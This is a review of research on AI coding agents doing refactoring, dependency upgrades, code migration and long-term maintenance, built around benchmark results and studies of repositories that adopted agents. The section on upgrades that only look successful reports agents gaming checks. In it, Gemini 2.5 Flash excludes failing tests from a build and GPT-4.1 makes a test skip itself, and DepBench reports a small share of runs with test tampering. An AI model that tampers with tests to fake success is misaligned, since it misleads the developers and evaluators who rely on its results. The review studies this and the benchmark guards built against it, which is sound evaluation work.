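With 170 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points, so the ranking of the top few models in OpenHands is unreliable. In some cases, the harness affected the score more than the model did. GPT-5.2 averaged 25 steps per task in the minimal harness and 115 in OpenHands, where it resolved almost twice as many tasks. Its score in the minimal harness may be low partly because it stopped too early.

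The results by language are even less certain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 53.6 percent of the TypeScript tasks and Gemini 3 Pro resolved none, but 25 of those 28 tasks come from a single project, the web framework Angular.

The most common failure was an incomplete refactoring. Shi and colleagues found that about 90 percent of the patches from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 changed 10 files or fewer, while the same share of reference patches changed up to about 20. The agents often changed the central code but missed some of the places that depended on it. They also tended to work longer when they failed, often making and undoing edits without reaching any more of the relevant files.

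### Why some large refactorings are easy

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, has 70 refactoring tasks with reference patches of 35 to 2,073 lines. Success generally fell as the patches got larger, but it rose slightly for patches above 571 lines, many of which were mass renames. A long refactoring can therefore be easier than a shorter one if it repeats the same simple edit.

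Differences between types of refactoring support this. The leading agents succeeded on 57 to 67 percent of tasks that moved code to a better place, which mostly means moving files and updating references to them. The two best agents succeeded on about 50 percent of tasks that broke up a large piece of code, and older models on 34 percent. CodeTaste includes an extreme case from gqlgen, a code generator for the Go language, whose developers had replaced the type name `interface{}` with its newer equivalent, `any`. GPT-5.2 made this replacement everywhere, across 231 files, when told only to modernise type declarations.

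Raghavendra and colleagues also measured how much the tests miss. Experts wrote an average of about 17 criteria for each task, and a language model judged the patches against them. The mandatory criteria cover whether the agent achieved the aim of the refactoring, removed the old code and avoided bad practices. In one comparison, every model would have scored 60 to 80 percent on tests alone, but the share of patches that met all the mandatory criteria was about 15 to 40 points lower. The best overall result, for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, was 48.6 percent.

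An example from k6, a tool for testing how websites cope with heavy traffic, shows what the criteria can catch. The agent had to replace a two-step way of running a program with a single method and delete what was no longer needed. Claude Opus 4.7 did both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left the two old ones, along with the stored data that only they used, so a maintainer would have had to understand and maintain two ways of doing the same job. Sonnet's patch also failed a test because it ran the program again when it should have reused an earlier result, but no test of behaviour would have detected the leftover methods and data.

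A task fails if the patch misses even one criterion, so an agent could score near 50 percent with patches that are mostly good and need one or two corrections.

### Checking structure with a program

A language model's judgment can vary, so some researchers have tried to check code structure automatically. For *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 21 small C++ projects, each with a tempting shortcut. The agent gets an ordinary request, usually for a new feature. Hidden tests check whether the change works, and a separate program checks whether the agent took the shortcut.

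In the simplest project, the agent has to make a function called `add` work for four types of number, over three requests:

```
// Works, but fails the structure check
int    add(int a, int b)     { return a + b; }
float  add(float a, float b) { return a + b; }
// ...and again for double and long long

// Works and passes the structure check
template <typename T>
T add(T a, T b) { return a + b; }
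```

The second version handles new types of number without any further edits. Most of the 23 combinations of model and setting wrote the first.

Across all the projects, 175 of 483 attempts passed both the tests and the structure check. Zhu and colleagues report that another 64 passed the tests but failed the structure check, which is more than a quarter of the attempts that passed the tests. Their breakdown by project adds up to only 32, which would make the share about 15 percent. With either figure, an evaluation based on tests alone would have counted a noticeable number of shortcuts as full successes.

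The structure checks are fairly crude. Many search the code for particular words, and in one project they require the name of a new type to match certain patterns. A sensible solution could fail because its author made a different choice, and some reviewers would accept four one-line versions of `add`. Zhu and colleagues tried the checks on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses before using them, which should have reduced such errors. They also didn't let the agents run commands, so an agent couldn't compile its code before submitting it, which probably explains some of the failures unrelated to structure.

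The success rate fell from 53.5 percent on projects with one request to 20.6 percent on those with several. Agents did worst when they had to keep parts of a program from depending on each other unnecessarily, succeeding in 2 of 46 attempts. Only two projects were of that kind, so the result suggests where agents struggle but does not give a reliable success rate.

### What agents refactor in Java projects

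Benchmarks can't show how often agents refactor in ordinary work. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,998 commits by coding agents in 1,613 open-source Java projects, using a tool that compares two versions of the code and recognises 103 types of refactoring. About 89 percent of the commits came from OpenAI Codex, so the results mostly describe that agent.

Refactoring was counted as an explicit aim of 26.1 percent of the commits, meaning that they contained at least one refactoring and their messages matched a list of keywords. That figure is probably too high, because the list includes words as general as "add", "fix" and "change". A commit with the message "Add login page" would count if the agent had also renamed a variable. A language model classified 11.4 percent of these commits as bug fixes. But more than a third of all the individual refactorings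 were in commits that didn't match the list, and a reviewer has to separate these unannounced changes from the main one.

Agents' refactorings were slightly more local than people's, with 27.6 percent affecting only code inside a function or similar block, compared with 24.4 percent in an earlier study of human developers. Renaming variables was the most common type, at 7.6 percent, compared with 3.3 percent for people. In both groups, more than half of the refactorings changed only the outward form of classes, functions or data fields, for example by renaming them.

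Agents and human developers differed more in their stated reasons for refactoring. Only 1.1 percent of the agents' refactoring commits were meant to remove duplication, while the figure for human developers was 13.7 percent. This fits the results from SlopCodeBench, where agents copied code and rarely merged the copies. But the human figure comes from an earlier study of Microsoft developers, so the two figures may differ partly because researchers collected them in different ways.

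Horikawa and colleagues also counted known design flaws, such as classes that depend on each other in a circle, and smaller flaws, such as overlong functions. The median change in both counts was zero. The averages fell because a few commits removed many flaws. Some classes became shorter and simpler, especially when agents split them, but the measurements cover only the refactored class and not the code that the agent moved elsewhere, which still has to be maintained.

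People don't reliably remove design flaws when they refactor either. An earlier study that the paper cites found that fewer than 10 percent of refactorings removed such flaws and more than 30 percent introduced new ones. The Java results are decent evidence that agents' refactoring seldom improves design by these measures, but they don't show that people would do better on the same code.

### Meta's RACER system

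Agents may do better when another tool tells them what to improve. Mockus, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale*, describe RACER, a system that looks for maintenance work across Meta's code and does it without waiting for a request. It works as follows:

1. Existing tools search for problems such as unused code, outdated functions and high cyclomatic complexity, and RACER creates a task for each.
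2. RACER or an engineer picks a task, and a coding agent works on it using a prepared set of instructions. Meta's engineers have written more than 500 of these.
3. The agent compiles and revises its code. For a complexity task, it continues until it has lowered the complexity or failed.
4. Automatic checks and a second agent review the result.
5. RACER chooses a suitable engineer, who accepts, edits or rejects the change.

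RACER avoids most of the difficulty of CodeTaste's Open Track because it selects problems that a tool can measure. But a confusing division of responsibilities may not show up in its measurements, and agents could meet its complexity targets just by splitting functions, as on SlopCodeBench.

Meta estimates how long engineers spend on a change by tracking their activity in editors, search tools and other programs. Time away from the computer doesn't count. The table compares the average time per change after RACER's general release.

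| Type of change | Time, relative to ordinary work |
|---|---|
| Ordinary change without RACER | 100% |
| Clean-up without RACER | 76% |
| RACER's change, edited by an engineer | 34% |
| RACER's change, accepted without edits | 4% |

Engineers accepted a little over a third of RACER's merged changes without editing them. Mockus and colleagues then estimated the overall saving:

> net saving = time the work would have taken by hand − engineers' time on RACER's changes − time spent building and maintaining RACER

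By their figures, the net saving was roughly 35 to 46 percent of the time the work would have taken by hand. They put the saving at about four months of work by several hundred engineers, but published only rescaled numbers, so nobody outside Meta can check the total.

The estimate assumes that each of RACER's changes would have taken an engineer as long as an average clean-up. If RACER's tasks were easier, the saving would be smaller, and it would disappear if they took 35 to 46 percent less time than average. It is also unclear how much of this work engineers would have done, since companies often postpone clean-up. Where they wouldn't have done it, RACER added maintenance work instead of saving time. The extra maintenance could still be useful, but every change needs a reviewer. Mockus and colleagues warn that a "wall of diffs", a pile of changes awaiting review, limits how much the system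 can do.

Mockus and colleagues tested whether the refactoring helped later work by comparing files refactored by RACER with files refactored by people. They measured how long engineers took to change each group of files before and after the refactoring, and adjusted for factors such as the engineer's experience and the size of the change. The time fell more for RACER's files, and the difference was statistically significant.

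This is encouraging because the study measured people's later work directly instead of relying on a static metric. But RACER may have chosen files that were easier to improve, as the researchers point out, and the follow-up lasted only two months. The results suggest that RACER's refactoring was at least as useful as people's, but without a comparison group of similar files that nobody refactored, they can't show how much time either kind saved.

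## Upgrading dependencies and migrating old code

A program can stop working even if nobody edits it, because other people keep changing the libraries, programming language and platform it relies on. A team can delay this by staying on old versions, but those eventually stop getting security fixes, and outside services can still retire the interfaces the program uses.

Upgrading a dependency often breaks existing code. *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of more than 22,000 Java packages in which about a third of releases, including minor ones, contained at least one breaking change. One upgrade can also force another. Version 3.0 of Spring Boot, a popular Java framework, requires Java 17, so a company on Java 8 has to upgrade Java first.

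Companies tend to put off upgrading dependencies and migrating old code. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero and Williams, 2026) describes migrations that are worth doing but rarely urgent enough to compete with new features. Upgrades are therefore a good test of whether agents can do maintenance that makes no visible difference to users.

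### An upgrade that breaks a program

*Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from js-wacz, a JavaScript tool for packaging web archives. The tool uses the glob library to find files whose names match a pattern.

```
// Written for glob 8.1.0
import glob from 'glob'
for (const file of glob.sync(path)) { ... }

// Repaired for glob 10.3.3
import { globSync } from 'glob'
for (const file of globSync(path)) { ... }
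```

The upgrade went as follows:

1. Dependabot, a program that proposes upgrades automatically, changed the required version from 8.1.0 to 10.3.3.
2. This broke js-wacz. It imported one object called `glob` and called that object's `sync` function, but the new version provides the function separately, under the name `globSync`.
3. A programmer corrected the import and the call.
4. The programmer made the same correction in a test, which had also used `glob.sync` to work out how many files to expect.

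Because of cases like the last step, evaluators can't simply forbid agents to edit tests during an upgrade.

### Why other benchmarks leave upgrades out

SWE-CI and SWE-Maintain leave out most of this work. For SWE-CI, Chen and colleagues split each project's history wherever the dependencies changed and took each task from within a single segment. This lets one software environment run both the starting code and the target code, but it also means that agents never have to deal with a changed library.

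Pan and colleagues excluded dependency-only updates, documentation-only changes and pure refactorings from SWE-Maintain, but a little adaptive work remains. They label 10 of the 300 changes as dependency or build work and 14 as compatibility work. These choices were made for practical reasons in both benchmarks, but the resulting scores are poor evidence of how well agents handle upgrades.

Luo, He and colleagues show that evaluators can test upgrades fairly. Their benchmark, DepBench, accepts a task only if the code passes or fails as expected in four situations:

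| Library | Program | Tests | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | Pass |
| New | Old | New | Fail |
| New | Repaired | New | Pass |
| Old | Repaired | New | Fail |

The second row confirms that the upgrade causes a failure, and the last ensures that an agent can't pass without upgrading. Only 203 of 4,660 candidate pull requests met all the requirements.

GPT-5.5 in Copilot CLI, the best of ten combinations of model and harness, solved 100 of the 203 tasks. The same model solved 70 in Claude Code. All ten combinations failed on the same 65 tasks. These upgrades are harder than most because the benchmark includes only those where a person had to add to the bot's change.

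The most common problem was an unfinished migration, which affected 36.5 percent of failed runs. In one project, a new version of a GitLab library used a larger number type for identifiers. Two agents updated the code that called the library, but left a helper function that converted the identifiers back to the old type.

Agents can also fail by preserving old behaviour. In one task, they had to upgrade a query library used by the database ArcadeDB, and the new version raised an error if a whole number grew too large. Two agents added code to keep the old behaviour and failed a hidden test that checked for the error. They could have learned about the change from the library's upgrade guide. But their instructions were only to upgrade the library, and some maintainers might have preferred to protect existing users from the new error.

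Luo, He and colleagues then gave agents a short procedure: read the migration guide, search for all the affected code and check the result. With it, GPT-5.5 solved 115 tasks instead of 100 in Copilot CLI, and 105 instead of 99 in OpenAI's Codex. The gains are encouraging but small enough that luck may explain part of them.

### How SWE-Chain works

DepBench tests single upgrades in programs that use a library. Lam, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Chain*, test the other side of the process, where the agent has to write the library's next release, then the one after that, always building on its own code. They built and ran the benchmark as follows:

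1. They took consecutive releases of nine Python packages, including Flask and pytest, and arranged them into 12 chains of 10 to 17 upgrades, 155 in all.
2. GPT-5.4 matched the developers' code changes to items in the release notes and wrote a requirement for each. There are 1,660 requirements.
3. For each release, the agent starts a new session with the requirements and its own code from the previous release. The researchers remove the package's test suite.
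4. Hidden tests check the result. If some can't run, for example because a function has the wrong name, the agent gets an error report and one chance to fix the code.

In SWE-Chain, pytest 8.2.1 must not crash on an unreadable folder that the user didn't ask it to test, and it must treat readable folders as before. The same release must support Python 3.13, so SWE-Chain includes some adaptive maintenance as well as fixes and features.

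The required tests are each release's fail-to-pass tests, and the main scores are:

> resolving rate = required tests passed ÷ all required tests
>
> precision = required tests passed ÷ (required tests passed + older tests newly broken)

Suppose a release has 50 required tests, and the agent passes 30 of them but breaks 10 older tests. The agent's resolving rate is 0.60 and its precision is 0.75. The F1 score combines the two the same way SWE-Milestone's score does, giving 0.67. An older test counts as broken only in the release where it stops passing, so the same failure doesn't lower the agent's precision in later releases.

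### What agents achieved on SWE-Chain

Lam and colleagues tested eight models in nine combinations with harnesses. These are some of the results after the agents' chance to fix errors, averaged over the 12 chains:

| Model and harness | Resolving rate | Precision | F1 | Tests passing at the end | Cost per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 60.8% | 80.6% | 68.5% | 91.9% | $150 |
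| GPT-5.5, Codex | 57.5% | 80.1% | 64.8% | 92.2% | $131 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | 51.8% | 76.3% | 59.2% | 90.9% | $42 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 47.5% | 72.2% | 54.9% | 90.4% | $40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 44.3% | 64.9% | 50.8% | 85.8% | $72 |
| GLM-5.1, OpenCode | 38.1% | 49.9% | 40.1% | 84.1% | $20 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, OpenCode | 20.2% | 34.2% | 21.2% | 70.3% | $10 |
| Average of all nine | 44.8% | 65.4% | 50.2% | 86.6% | |

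The packages were still mostly working at the end, but the agents had failed more than half of the tests of new behaviour. The resolving rate, averaged over the agents, ranged from 23.3 percent on the hardest chain to 68.5 percent on the easiest. Larger packages and larger releases tended to be harder.

The chance to fix errors raised average precision from 54.0 to 65.4 percent, so some of the original failures were only mismatched names or similar problems. The resolving rate rose by just 5.1 points.

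Like SWE-CI, SWE-Chain has no comparison runs on the developers' code, so the cost of the agents' earlier mistakes is unknown.

Lam and colleagues' experiment on one pytest chain is more informative about preservation. When the requirements described only the problems to solve, Claude Opus 4.7 had a resolving rate of 62.6 percent but a precision of 7.8 percent. When the requirements also included the expected behaviour and the limits on what could change, its resolving rate rose only to 66.1 percent, but its precision rose to 88.1 percent. GPT-5.5's precision rose from 9.5 to 92.1 percent.

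This suggests that agents preserve existing behaviour much better when someone tells them what to preserve. The size of the effect is uncertain, because one mistake can break many tests at once, as on SWE-Milestone.

### Moving Java programs to a newer version

Many companies still have programs written for Java 8, which came out in 2014. *MigrationBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,102 such programs, including 300 chosen for testing agents. In a minimal migration, the program has to build and pass its tests under Java 17. A maximal migration also requires the latest major versions of the program's libraries.

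In the paper's 2026 edition, a simple agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7 percent of the minimal migrations, but its code met the maximal standard in only 15.3 percent of cases. Its instructions didn't mention libraries and allowed it to stop once the build and tests succeeded. In other setups, Liu and colleagues asked for the latest versions, and in some of these they also supplied the version numbers or upgraded the libraries automatically first. The best maximal result in these setups was 53.3 percent, so much of the gap between the minimal and maximal results came from the agent's instructions and the help it had.

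FreshBrew has 228 Java projects with fairly thorough tests. The best score in 2025 was from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which successfully moved 52.3 percent of the projects to Java 17. That model is now old, but the study's findings about false successes are still useful.

### Upgrades that only look successful

If success means that the build finishes without a failed test, an agent can succeed by getting rid of the failing tests. In one FreshBrew project, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the build settings to exclude two of them. In another, GPT-4.1 made a test skip itself on newer versions of Java. In simplified form:

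```
test_native_loader():
    if java_version > 8:
        return                    # passes without checking anything
    add_to_program(test_library)
    check that the library loads
```

The test had relied on an internal detail of Java 8, so it did need changing. But the agent should have found another way to load the library, because after its edit nothing checked that loading worked.

Benchmarks guard against this in different ways:

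| Benchmark | Guard | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| MigrationBench | The names of the tests must stay the same, and the number of tests may not fall | A test that keeps its name but checks nothing |
| FreshBrew | The share of code lines that the tests run may not fall by more than 5 percentage points | A weakened test that covered little code |
| DepBench and SWE-Chain | Evaluators use hidden tests that the agent can't edit | Faults that the hidden tests miss |

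FreshBrew's guard reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 63.2 to 52.3 percent. Some of that drop may not have been cheating, because the guard also catches broken upgrades that pass the tests. In one case, o3-mini upgraded a business application whose order-tracking component then failed to load. The application caught and logged the error, so the test passed, but the guard detected that the tests were running less of the code.

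The guard also misses some cheating. In the 50 attempts May and colleagues examined, honest changes always reduced coverage by less than 2.5 points, but many dishonest ones also stayed under the 5-point limit.

Tampering was fairly rare in DepBench. Language models reviewed the 1,262 failed runs and found clear tampering in 71, or 5.6 percent. Far more runs failed because the agent left the migration unfinished. Even untampered tests can miss a bad upgrade. Luo, He and colleagues cite a case that Spotify reported in September 2026, in which an automated upgrade passed the company's checks, then failed after release and affected users.

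### Moving whole programs to a new language or framework

A larger migration might rewrite a C library in Rust or move a website from one framework to another. Here an agent doesn't even need to tamper with the tests, because the old program already passes them. Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, deal with this in 20 migrations by checking each result in three stages:

1. A language model reads the old and new code and decides whether the migration really happened.
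2. Fixed tests compare the new program's behaviour with the old one's. There are 130,118 checks across the 20 tasks.
3. Six agents each spend up to an hour looking for a difference that the tests missed. They have to prove it with a test that passes on the old program and fails on the new one.

A run scores zero if it fails either of the first two stages. Otherwise it gets 40 points, plus 10 for each of the six agents that finds no difference.

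Eight models at various levels of reasoning effort made 520 attempts, and only 28 passed every stage. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest setting, scored 47.0 out of 100 and fully succeeded on 5 of the 20 tasks. Agents averaged 31.4 points when they replaced the tools that build a program, but 5.6 when they rewrote it in another language.

The paper says that 30 runs preserved behaviour by skipping the migration, but at least five of them had translated a C program into Rust line by line. These translations kept the original's manual memory management and so gained little of Rust's safety, a real defect that led the reviewing model to reject them.

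A much larger group of 252 runs completed the migration but changed the program's behaviour. Of the 340 runs that passed the first stage, 58 percent passed at least 99 percent of the fixed checks, and 18 runs failed exactly one. Four models moved a website to a new framework and passed 21,768 of 21,769 checks, but changed the format of its URLs, which would break users' bookmarks. The low scores suggest that agents can't finish these migrations unsupervised, but their work may still be useful, because a programmer might fix such a fault quickly once a test had found it.

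The last stage found faults that nobody had planned for. Of the 88 runs that passed the first two stages, 60 failed the last one because at least one of the six agents found a difference.

### Migrations at Google

Google has used language models for several large migrations. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports one involving JUnit, a Java testing framework. In three months, the company migrated 5,359 files containing more than 149,000 lines of code. Programmers committed about 87 percent of the AI-written code without changing it, and the main bottleneck was human review.

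Reviewers accepted most of the code, but these figures don't measure how many faults appeared later. Review is especially important here because JUnit files contain tests, and a migrated test can pass even if it checks less than the original.

Google's advertising division used AI to help change numerical identifiers from 32 to 64 bits before they could run out. The AI wrote 80 percent of the submitted changes by itself, and Google estimates that the work took half as long as it would have by hand. *SDAD* (2026) describes a similar time saving in a year-long Google study of 39 migrations, in which three developers made 595 code changes. That saving is based on the participants' own reports, and the study had no comparison group doing the same work by hand.

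At Bloomberg, according to Corchero and Williams, fixed rules do as much of each migration as possible, and the model rewrites only particular files, using context the system has already gathered. Liu and colleagues tested a similar approach on MigrationBench, in which an ordinary program upgraded the libraries and an agent then repaired whatever broke. This worked about as well as leaving everything to the agent, and used the language model 11 percent less.

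## What happened to repositories after they adopted agents

Companies often report time savings from agents without a comparison group, so it's hard to know how the same teams would have done without agents. Open-source repositories are better suited to this question because their full history is public and many similar projects never adopted an agent. Several studies from 2026 compare repositories that adopted agents with ones that didn't.

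### How difference-in-differences works

A project that adopts an agent would have changed in the following months anyway. Difference-in-differences is a way of estimating how much of the change is due to the agent. Suppose researchers add up the complexity of all the code in two groups of projects:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopted an agent | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Similar projects that didn't | 800 | 1,000 |

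Complexity rose by 500 points among the adopters and by 200 among the others, so subtracting gives an estimated effect of 300 points for the agent. The studies described here compare growth rates instead. Complexity grew by a factor of 1.5 among the adopters and 1.25 among the others. Since 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2, the estimated effect is an increase of 20 percent.

This is right only if the adopters would also have grown by 25 percent without the agent. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the two groups were growing at the same rate before adoption.

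Projects adopt agents in different months, so the researchers fit a model to data from every month in which a project had not yet adopted an agent, including all months from projects that never adopted one. They use the model to predict what would have happened in each adopting project without the agent, then average the differences between the predictions and the actual outcomes.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

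Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) searched GitHub for Cursor settings files and found 806 repositories with at least 10 stars that had added one by March 2025. It treated the date of the first such file as the adoption date. It compared these repositories with 1,380 that had never adopted Cursor but used the same programming languages and had similar records of activity, following both groups month by month until August 2025.

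The gain in speed was large but brief. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected and made 55 percent more commits. The gain in commits fell to about 15 percent in the second month, and after that neither measure was significantly above the expected level.

The researchers used SonarQube, a program that checks code without running it, to count warnings and measure cognitive complexity. Cognitive complexity is similar to cyclomatic complexity but is meant to reflect how hard code is to follow. For example, nested conditions add extra points. After adoption, warnings were on average 30 percent above the expected level and cognitive complexity was 42 percent above it, and these increases didn't fade.

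Many of the new warnings seem to have been minor. In a sample from the adopters, new warnings about naming rose from 12 to 33 a month per repository, while those about logic errors rose only from 7.6 to 9.7.

He and colleagues think that poorer code may have slowed the projects down. In their data, more complexity and more warnings did predict less new code the following month, but complexity would have had to at least triple to cancel Cursor's boost, so this can't be the whole explanation. They also suggest that people became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. This fits the data better, because output stayed higher in months when somebody was still editing the Cursor settings.

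*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found a similar pattern in one of its two groups of open-source projects, where commits rose briefly after AI adoption and then declined. The other group had no reliable jump in commits.

The findings on quality are less certain than those on speed. He et al. repeated the analysis with two other forms of difference-in-differences. One also showed increases in warnings and complexity. The other, which estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters, showed small decreases in both that weren't statistically significant. Some of those monthly groups are small, so this version could have missed a real increase, but the researchers still advise caution about the quality results because the results differed between methods.

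### Projects that adopted autonomous agents

A programmer using Cursor usually works alongside the agent, but autonomous agents such as Codex and Devin can take on a whole task and submit a pull request. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) used nearly the same method to study what happens after a project receives its first pull request from such an agent.

The adopters fall into two groups. In 401 repositories, the agent was the first AI tool to leave any trace. Another 117 already had settings files for an AI editor. The table compares both groups with the Cursor adopters. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

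| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | (+2.6%) | +36.3% | (+3.1%) |
| Lines added | +28.6% | +76.6% | (−6.3%) |
| Warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | (+19.0%) |
| Complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |
| Share of lines that are duplicated | (+7.0%) | (+7.9%) | (−0.9%) |

In projects new to AI tools, lines added more than tripled in the month they adopted agents and were still at least 49 percent above the expected level in each of the next six months. In projects that already used AI editors, commits rose slightly for a short time, then fell below the expected level. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these projects had already gained most of the benefit of AI. They were also more popular and received more pull requests, so reviewing the agents' work may have slowed them down.

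The pattern in the first group could arise because agents favour new output over the condition of the code. It could also reflect users' priorities, since people choose what to ask agents for, and a team may adopt an agent because it wants features quickly. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

The evidence for the second group is weaker. Only 73 comparison projects matched this group, and the group's complexity was already significantly above the prediction two months before the first agent pull request. Some of the 43 percent increase must therefore have a cause other than the agents, possibly the AI editors.

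### Whether complexity only grew with the code

The complexity figures in both studies are totals for the whole codebase. If a project has 100 functions with a complexity of 5 each, its total is 500. Adding 40 equally simple functions raises the total by 40 percent, although no part of the program has become harder to follow.

He and colleagues adjusted their main estimates for lines of code, which should have removed much of this effect. But they also ran a second model that takes more account of how each project changes over time, and in that model a codebase 10 percent larger had about 8 percent more complexity. After adjusting for size, this model found that Cursor increased complexity by only 9 percent and had no significant effect on warnings. The 9 percent is relative to the previous month's complexity, so the lasting effect could be somewhat larger. Even so, most of the 42 percent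 may reflect the amount of code.

Agarwal and colleagues give no similar estimate for autonomous agents. Size could explain a great deal for projects new to AI tools, where lines added rose by 77 percent. It is a less convincing explanation for projects that already used AI editors, because they didn't add more lines than expected.

Dividing by size can mislead in the other direction. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) studied structural faults, such as packages that depend on each other in a circle, in 74 Java repositories that adopted agents and 77 that didn't. The number of faults barely changed (+1.1 percent, not significant), while the amount of code grew by 12.8 percent. Faults per thousand lines therefore fell, by 6.7 percent, which could be mistaken for an improvement.

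| Measure | What happens if a project adds ordinary code | What the studies found |
|---|---|---|
| Total complexity | Rises | Up 35 to 43 percent, but only 9 percent for Cursor in the model that better accounts for size |
| Total warnings | Rises | Up 18 to 30 percent, but no significant effect for Cursor in the same model |
| Share of duplicated lines | Stays about the same | No significant change |
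| Structural faults per thousand lines | Falls, unless faults grow as fast as the code | Down 6.7 percent, with no significant change in the number of faults |

These results are good evidence that adopters ended up with more code to maintain, but weaker evidence that each part of it was worse. A team with 40 percent more functions has more to read, test and upgrade, even if every function is simple.

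Larsen and Moghaddam followed projects for only six months after adoption, so structural faults may yet catch up with the growth in code.

### Projects with written instructions for agents

Some teams commit files that tell agents how to work on the project, for instance by listing its coding conventions. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) asked whether projects with such files fared better. They first built a scale for classifying the files, using 441 private repositories from 27 companies. Two thirds of the repositories had no AI instructions or settings that met the scale's criteria.

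The researchers then applied the scale to the open-source projects from Agarwal and colleagues' study. The table covers only projects where an agent was the first AI tool, because almost all the other projects had committed instructions.

| Average change after adoption | Without committed instructions | With committed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
| Warnings | +24.1% | +14.0% |
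| Share of lines that are duplicated | +15.4% | +14.2% |
| Commits | +37.6% | +27.5% |
| Lines added | +48.1% | +68.7% |

Code size can't easily explain the gap in complexity. Projects with instructions had a larger increase in lines added than projects without them, yet their complexity rose by only half as much.

The timing makes it hard to conclude that a few pages of instructions halve the added complexity. The researchers classified each project by its files in November 2025, at the end of the study. Only 3.8 percent of the projects counted as having instructions had committed any before the month they adopted an agent, so many of the instructions may have been added after the complexity increased.

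Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that this probably hides part of the benefit, because teams may write instructions in response to bad code. The benefit could also be overstated, because teams that get good results from agents may keep using them and eventually write instructions, while disappointed teams may not.

Projects with instructions also had far more stars on average than those without, and their teams may have reviewed code more strictly or used better models. The gap in outcomes could also be partly due to chance. Based on a rough calculation from the published standard errors, it is about 1.3 times its own standard error, well short of statistical significance.

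In SlopCodeBench, agents' programs were less eroded when the prompt asked for clean code, so it is plausible that instructions committed to a repository also help. To test this properly, researchers would have to add such instructions to a random selection of projects before the agents start work.

### How often people change agent-written code later

If agents' code were poor, people should have to change it often. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* tested this on 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people in the same 100 repositories. The agents' files received about half as many commits in the first month, and each commit tended to change a smaller share of the file. The paper, presented at the EASE 2026 conference, gives three possible reasons:

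- the code is sound and needs little attention;
- developers avoid it because they find it hard to understand;
- nobody is really using it.

The gap narrowed starting in the fourth month. Over the whole period, which was at least six months for every file, the agents' files received 1,543 commits, 9 percent fewer than the 1,695 for the human files.

The types of change also count against the second and third reasons. Agents' files received 336 commits that added features, compared with 256 for human files, so people were evidently using and extending many of them. Agents' files also received fewer bug fixes, 181 compared with 284. This could mean that the code was sounder, or that developers may keep agents away from the most difficult code. The researchers didn't control for how complicated or important the files were.

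Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) show in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* how easily such results can change. They followed 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 merged pull requests and analysed them in 88 ways. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, usually lasted longer than human code before anyone changed it. In the researchers' earlier analysis of the same pull requests, these lines were about 24 percent less likely than human lines to be changed at any given moment.

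Across repositories, 15 of 22 analyses found that people changed Devin's code sooner, but those analyses treated every line as separate evidence. One commit can change hundreds of lines, so this greatly overstates the amount of evidence. When Rahman and colleagues accounted for lines changing together, only 3 of the 22 analyses found a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

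They also found that simple rules for recognising bug fixes are unreliable. One commit had a message beginning with "fix:" but only restyled the code. The researchers used language models to classify the commits, corrected for the models' errors, and found that about one in four changes fixed a defect, whether an agent or a person had written the original code. The EASE study also classified commits automatically, so classification errors may partly explain its lower share of bug fixes.

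*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and looked for reverts, commits that undo an earlier change. The revert rate was 6.1 percent for Codex, 11.5 percent for people and 14.5 percent for Devin. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate. This variation is a good reason not to treat all agents as one group. But most of the agents' pull requests came from projects outside the human sample, so differences between projects may explain some of it.

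None of the five agents needed more follow-up commits per changed line than people did. Here too, dividing by size can make large changes look better than they are. The median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, so the same number of follow-up commits would give Claude Code a much lower rate.

Some studies found that agents' code needs more repair. Rahman and colleagues cite one in which agents' pull requests were more likely than people's to need a fix within 30 days. Counts of later edits don't measure how difficult each edit was. In controlled comparisons, Patel and colleagues found that most of the models tested did worse on later tasks when starting from code they had written themselves.

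### Duplication and churn

The best-known warnings about duplicated and short-lived code come from GitClear, a company that sells software for analysing developers' work. Its 2025 report, based on 211 million changed lines, described fourfold growth in copied code. Its reports also suggest that programmers revise AI-assisted code more often. These figures are worth investigating, but they aren't evidence that agents caused the increase, because they follow all the code in a sample over several years and can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed.

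The studies with comparison groups don't settle whether duplication increased. Neither He and colleagues nor Agarwal and colleagues found a significant increase. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found a significant increase of 14 to 15 percent, both in projects with instructions and in those without. Agarwal and colleagues had estimated only 7.9 percent for almost the same projects taken together. The overall average should fall between the averages for the two groups, so the estimate evidently depends on details of the analysis.

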